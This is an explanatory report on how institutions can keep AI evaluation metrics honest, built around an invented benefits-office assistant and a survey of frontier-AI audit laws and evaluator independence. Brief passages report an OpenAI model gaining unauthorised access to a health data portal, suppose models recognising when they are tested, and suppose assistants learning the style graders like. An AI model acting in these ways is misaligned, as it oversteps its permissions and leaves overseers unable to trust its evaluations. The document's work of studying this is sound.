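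A buyer should record the model version and date of every trial it relies on, because the size of an effect is likely to change with the next model. Findings about a measure, such as the difference between having access to a tutor and using it, are more likely to last.

### Signs that a metric is decaying

An institution can look for signs that a metric is becoming less reliable even before it has much outcome data. Gasser and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing whether metrics still track what they should. Their warning signs include contamination and the three below.

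| Sign | Harmless explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores suddenly approach the maximum | The systems really have improved | Write new, harder questions |
| Differences between the leading systems shrink | All the suppliers have reached a good standard | Compare outcomes for the highest and lowest scorers |
| Scores rise while outcomes stay level or worsen | Something other than the AI system is affecting the outcomes | Sort the bad outcomes by cause |

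Suppose ten assistants score between 85% and 97% one year and between 95% and 98% the next, so the test now barely separates them. If the assistants have all become better, the test has served its purpose, and the office needs a harder test only if it still wants to rank them. If they have all learned the style the markers like, the ranking is useless and the scores are too high.

B's results show the third sign, so the reviewers read all 460 upheld complaints and sort them by cause.

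| Cause of complaint (invented figures) | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 110 | 60 |
| Claimant reached staff too late | 50 | 160 |
| Other | 40 | 40 |
| All | 200 | 260 |

The rise in the score was genuine. Wrong answers on the test fell from 6% to 3%, and complaints about wrong advice fell by nearly half. But the reviewers found that the supplier had changed B at the start of the second period to ask several questions before answering or passing a claimant to staff. The extra questions made its advice more accurate but delayed claimants who needed to speak to staff, and some missed a deadline as a result.

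The office already tracked whether B passed the right claimants to staff, and that figure had not changed. Nobody had measured how long B took to pass them on. Expert marks still measure the accuracy of B's advice, but since the update they have been less useful for predicting whether claimants get their problems solved.

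## Who owns the metric and how it is changed

The benefits office in the invented example now has to change its standard, and everyone who could make the change has an interest in the outcome. The supplier wants to keep a test on which system B scores 97%, the head of service would rather not explain 60 extra complaints, and the finance director likes the savings. An institution should therefore settle who may change a metric, and how, before it gets a bad result.

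### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| An owner whom nobody rewards for the score | Someone with a target to meet adjusts the definition until the figures look good | The owner needs the service manager's permission to change anything |
| Metric, pass mark and exclusions recorded before testing | People pick the rule that lets their favourite win | The record is vague enough to fit any result |
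| An evaluator with different incentives | The tester overlooks faults that would be expensive to report | The evaluator checks paperwork and never tests the system |
| A written reason whenever a decision departs from the number | A committee ignores an unwelcome score without explaining why | Every reason is a stock phrase about operational needs |
| A route for staff and affected people to challenge the metric | The institution is the last to learn of a harm that others can see | Challenges go to the person who designed the metric |
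| A change log | Scores from different years look comparable although the definition has changed | The log lists what changed but not why |
| A sunset date, when the metric lapses unless someone shows it is still valid | A metric survives because ending it is nobody's job | The institution renews everything each year without new evidence |

The companies that create and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), so separate ownership of metrics matters a great deal. The same evaluation can serve as marketing, a governance tool, and evidence for or against regulation.

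Institutions often forget to record exclusions in advance. Suppose that after B failed its first test with 364 out of 400, the supplier had persuaded the office that 12 of the 36 questions B got wrong were ambiguous. Without them, B would have scored 364 out of 388, or 93.8%, and passed. Some of those 12 may have been ambiguous, but so may some of the questions B got right. The office now lets experts remove a question only before they have seen any assistant's answer to it.

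Counting overrides of the score can reveal a pattern that no single written reason would. Suppose the office overrides a score ten times in two years, and eight of the overrides favour the supplier. If overrides were equally likely to go either way, eight or more would favour the supplier only about 5% of the time. The supplier may still have deserved all eight, but someone outside the service should read the reasons.

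### Roles and a review calendar

| Role in the invented office | Who holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the metric | The internal auditor | Has no target for savings, complaints or scores |
| Decision-maker | The head of service | Cannot change a definition or pass mark |
| Outside evaluator | A benefits expert from another region, on a fixed fee for a single two-year term | Cannot work for a bidder during the term or the year after |
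| Challenge panel | Two claimants, a frontline adviser and a member of the welfare charity | Cannot change the metric, but the owner must answer in writing within 30 days |
| Supplier | The company that sells B | Can comment on changes but cannot see live questions |

The owner keeps the calendar:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every month | A caseworker follows up 100 conversations, and the owner counts upheld complaints |
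| Every test round | Experts replace 100 questions, and the owner compares results on old and new ones |
| Every update to B | The supplier reports what it changed, and the office tests the new version before claimants use it |
| Every six months | The owner compares the score with complaints and solved problems |
| Every year | The outside evaluator recommends renewing, changing or dropping each metric |

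### Overseeing the instruments

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay by Gasser and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the fullest recent argument for putting effort into monitoring the metric, even though an office's main concern is the assistant itself. When a benchmark stops working, developers and regulators usually build a harder one. Gasser and colleagues think this treats every failure as a local technical fault, although the same competitive pressure will make the replacement unreliable too. They want institutions to govern measurement systems as carefully as the technologies they measure. They propose periodic independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses that make a benchmark invalid unless someone revalidates it.

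They also want institutions to learn from each failure, and they borrow an idea from the management theorist Chris Argyris. In single-loop learning, an institution replaces a worn-out benchmark with a better one. In double-loop learning, it also asks which assumption made the old benchmark look adequate. For example, the invented office had assumed that accurate advice was enough however long claimants waited. Writing harder questions in response to complaints would have left that assumption in place.

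A measure close to the goal can hold up for a long time, as waiting times in English emergency departments apparently did despite some gaming. Gasser and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that all metrics decay under enough pressure. Their practical advice still holds, because an institution can't tell in advance which of its metrics will last.

The proposal also raises the question of who oversees the overseers. The proposed body would mainly evaluate the evaluations, but it would also have to examine its own instruments. More layers of review would not settle the matter if every layer relied on the same scores. The chain of reviews ends when someone compares the score with an outcome recorded separately, such as upheld complaints.

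### Three objections

**Regulated parties need stable rules.** A developer that has planned around one standard will reasonably resent a new one, as in the dispute over the EU's compute threshold. Sunset clauses can also give a supplier a reason to delay the review, because it may face no standard at all if a metric lapses before anyone replaces it. The invented office therefore decides in advance that a lapsed metric cannot justify a new purchase, but that a supplier already in service must keep meeting the old minimum until the office replaces it.

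Gasser and colleagues prefer agreed procedures to fixed numbers. If a platform rewards user engagement, for instance, they would have its engineers, independent researchers and affected users meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. Such a panel can adapt when a metric fails, but it is easier to influence than a fixed number. The engineers know the system best and will attend every meeting, so a panel without fixed criteria will probably drift towards their view.

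Having several evaluators would help, but only if their interests really differ. The office also limits the owner's discretion. The owner can propose a stricter minimum based on complaints alone, but relaxing one requires new evidence and the outside evaluator's written agreement. This makes the standard a little too rigid, but the office prefers that to a standard that gets easier each time the supplier complains.

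The most serious objection is that small institutions cannot afford these arrangements, because much of the cost is fixed. The invented office pays £8,900 a year: £3,600 for the owner's time, £4,800 for the outside evaluator and £500 for the panel. That is less than five pence per conversation across 200,000 conversations, but an office with 5,000 would pay £1.78 per conversation.

Ten such offices could share an evaluator and a test, cutting the cost to about 18 pence, but they would also share the evaluator's mistakes, and a supplier that learned to beat the test would beat it in all ten. An office that can afford none of this can still name an owner outside the service, write a dated page before testing, and put an expiry date on it. Public bodies in the US may not need new powers to do more. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing law on performance measurement, evidence-based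 policymaking and procurement already provides the mandate and authority for ongoing evaluation.

### Agreeing the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a working compromise between stable rules and changing products. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan. As Gasser and colleagues describe it, the plan sets out which modifications the manufacturer will make once the device is in use, how it will validate them, and how it will assess their effects. They write that FDA guidance requires such a plan, but under US law it is optional. Once a plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one.

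This answers much of the first two objections. The manufacturer knows which changes it can make, and the regulator uses its discretion before anyone knows whom a particular change will favour. But the plan can't cover changes nobody foresaw, and it governs changes to the product, whereas Gasser and colleagues are concerned with changes to the test. The invented office borrows the idea and writes a plan for changes to its standard into the supplier's contract.

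| Change to the standard | Notice | Evidence the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing test questions | None | Two experts have checked each new question |
| Adding or raising a minimum after a review | Three months, during which results do not count against the supplier | The new measure predicts solved problems in new conversations |
| Changing the goal or the main metric | A new contract | A new one-page specification |

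### What the law requires

Governments have started to write some of these safeguards into law, mainly for developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that such laws generally leave developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Developers must document their methods, but they still both own and evaluate the metric.

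The governor of Illinois signed a similar but stricter law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the California and New York laws do not require this, and that fines in Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

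The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Question | What the Illinois text provides |
|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer |
| What protects the auditor's independence? | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
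| What can the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises |
| What must the report contain? | Any material deviations from the law's requirements, an assessment of internal controls, the methods, and any conflicts of interest |
| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days of the developer receiving it |

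The text also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. It lets employees challenge their employer as well, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and protection for staff who raise safety concerns.

The law calls for an audit of compliance, though DLA Piper describes the new duty as an audit of AI models. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The developer wrote that framework and chose its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If it chose a test that measures the wrong thing and applied it faithfully, it could still pass the audit.

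An earlier corporate audit had a similar gap. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an AI audit. An outside firm examined how well the company's business units had adopted its published ethics principles, and reviewed particular projects closely. The main difficulties were common to large organisations, such as agreeing on standards across the company, deciding what the audit should cover and measuring outcomes. Mökander and Floridi think the company got valuable feedback. But nobody tested the code or outputs of individual AI systems, so the audit provided no evidence that any of them worked well.

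Illinois legislators argued about who would be competent to do the audits. The news company CNHI reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Later amendments set qualifications, and the engrossed text requires "demonstrated competence". TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions. According to the radio station Rewind 93.5, the bill's sponsor expects small specialist firms and large accounting firms to do the audits. The accounting firms know how to check controls, but it is less clear whether they can tell a good test of dangerous capabilities from a bad one.

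News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits. Australia's push for independent checks followed an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to the public health system. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation that would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, with a regulator to enforce it (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026).

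Official information confirms only part of this plan. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* states that an office set up on 15 July will design and legislate an Australian AI standard. It also mentions data centre requirements and copyright protection. The evidence for the evaluation duty is Xinhua's report of the Prime Minister's announcement. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* expected legislation early in 2027. The bill will have to settle who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

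### Who pays the evaluator

A ban on paying for results, like the one in Illinois, leaves a subtler incentive in place, because a mild report can help an auditor keep its client. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from one developer. It expects to keep the work for five more years after a mild report, but for only one after a harsh one. The harsh report would cost it $800,000 in profit, even though every payment is fixed.

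The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks all frontier companies to place outside evaluators inside their organisations. It says these evaluators should keep full editorial control and work for organisations that frontier companies do not own or govern. It also says those organisations should have no other significant business with frontier companies and take no payment that depends on findings. The letter calls for more than one evaluating organisation, and for evaluators to disclose where they disagree.

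Joe Bak-Coleman thinks such rules are too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces the money and staff that connect the forum's twelve members with the AI industry and with charities in the effective altruism movement. For example, the head of one organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he examines the forum's detailed standard for independence. He argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also go easy on a company to be invited back.

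These connections are evidence of conflicts of interest but not of distorted findings. Barring everyone who has worked in the industry would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. His point about future access is the hardest to answer, because disclosure doesn't remove the incentive. A guaranteed term would, so the invented office hires its evaluator for two years and rules out renewal. For frontier models, a regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, who would still bear the cost but could no longer choose their evaluators.

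### Why access is not enough

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release misses important risks. A model may already have done harm inside the company that built it. Many risks depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The model may also recognise the test. Apollo would benefit if companies agreed, because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its argument holds regardless.

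Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

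The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies even to evaluators who can read every document. They still need a claim to test, a result that would count against it, enough cases to tell whether the claim holds, and the right to publish what they find. The invented office had complete access to B's conversations for a year before anyone looked for the delays in them.

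### The office revises its standard

The internal auditor starts with the year's 1,200 follow-ups. In each half of the year, the caseworker judged that 180 of the 600 claimants had needed a member of staff.

| Claimants who needed staff (invented figures) | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Reached staff within ten minutes | 129 of 150 solved (86%) | 51 of 60 solved (85%) |
| Waited longer or gave up | 12 of 30 solved (40%) | 48 of 120 solved (40%) |
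| All | 141 of 180 solved (78%) | 99 of 180 solved (55%) |

Among the other 420 claimants in each period, the number whose problem was solved rose slightly, from 333 to 339, so the whole decline came from people who needed staff. Those who reached staff equally quickly were about as likely as before to have their problem solved, but four times as many people had to wait. The auditor proposes a new minimum for the share of claimants needing staff who reach them within ten minutes.

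The finance director suggests taking this figure from the handover log, which would cost nothing. The auditor refuses because the log omits everyone who gave up before a handover, just as the Canadian satisfaction surveys left out callers who never reached an agent. The head of service wants to limit B to two questions per conversation, but some housing cases need more. The supplier objects that the office's own staff cause part of the delay. The auditor agrees and records the time before B hands over separately from the time after, so the supplier is responsible only for its part of the delay.

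Assistant B achieved 83% in its first six months. Each check covers 180 claimants, so an assistant whose true rate is 83% would fall below 80% by chance in about one check in ten, but below 75% in less than 1% of checks. The office therefore sets the minimum at 75%.

Under the contract, the new minimum does not count for three months. The supplier uses the time to make B ask fewer questions before a handover. In 300 new follow-ups, 90 claimants needed staff, and 72 of those claimants (80%) reached staff within ten minutes. Of those 72, 61 (85%) had their problem solved, compared with 8 of the other 18 (44%). The measure therefore still predicts outcomes in conversations the auditor had not used to design it. The margin of error on the 80% is about eight points, and the office waits for six months of results before it decides whether B meets the minimum.

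Expert marks fall from 97% to 95% over the same three months but stay above the pass mark. The share of all claimants whose problem was solved recovers from 73% to 79%. The supplier points out that its score has dropped, and the auditor records the objection in the change log with the rest of the revision.

| Entry | What the invented office records |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 60 extra upheld complaints in six months while the score rose |
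| Mistaken assumption | Accurate advice is enough, however long it takes to reach staff |
| Change | At least 75% of claimants who need staff reach them within ten minutes; giving up counts as a failure |
| Rejected alternatives | Harder questions; figures from the handover log; a limit of two questions |
| Effect on earlier results | B would have passed in the first six months (83%) and failed in the next six (33%) |
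| Objections | The supplier's, on staff delays (accepted) and on its lower score (noted) |
| Sunset date | Twelve months from now, unless new follow-ups show that claimants who reach staff quickly are still at least 20 points more likely to have their problem solved |
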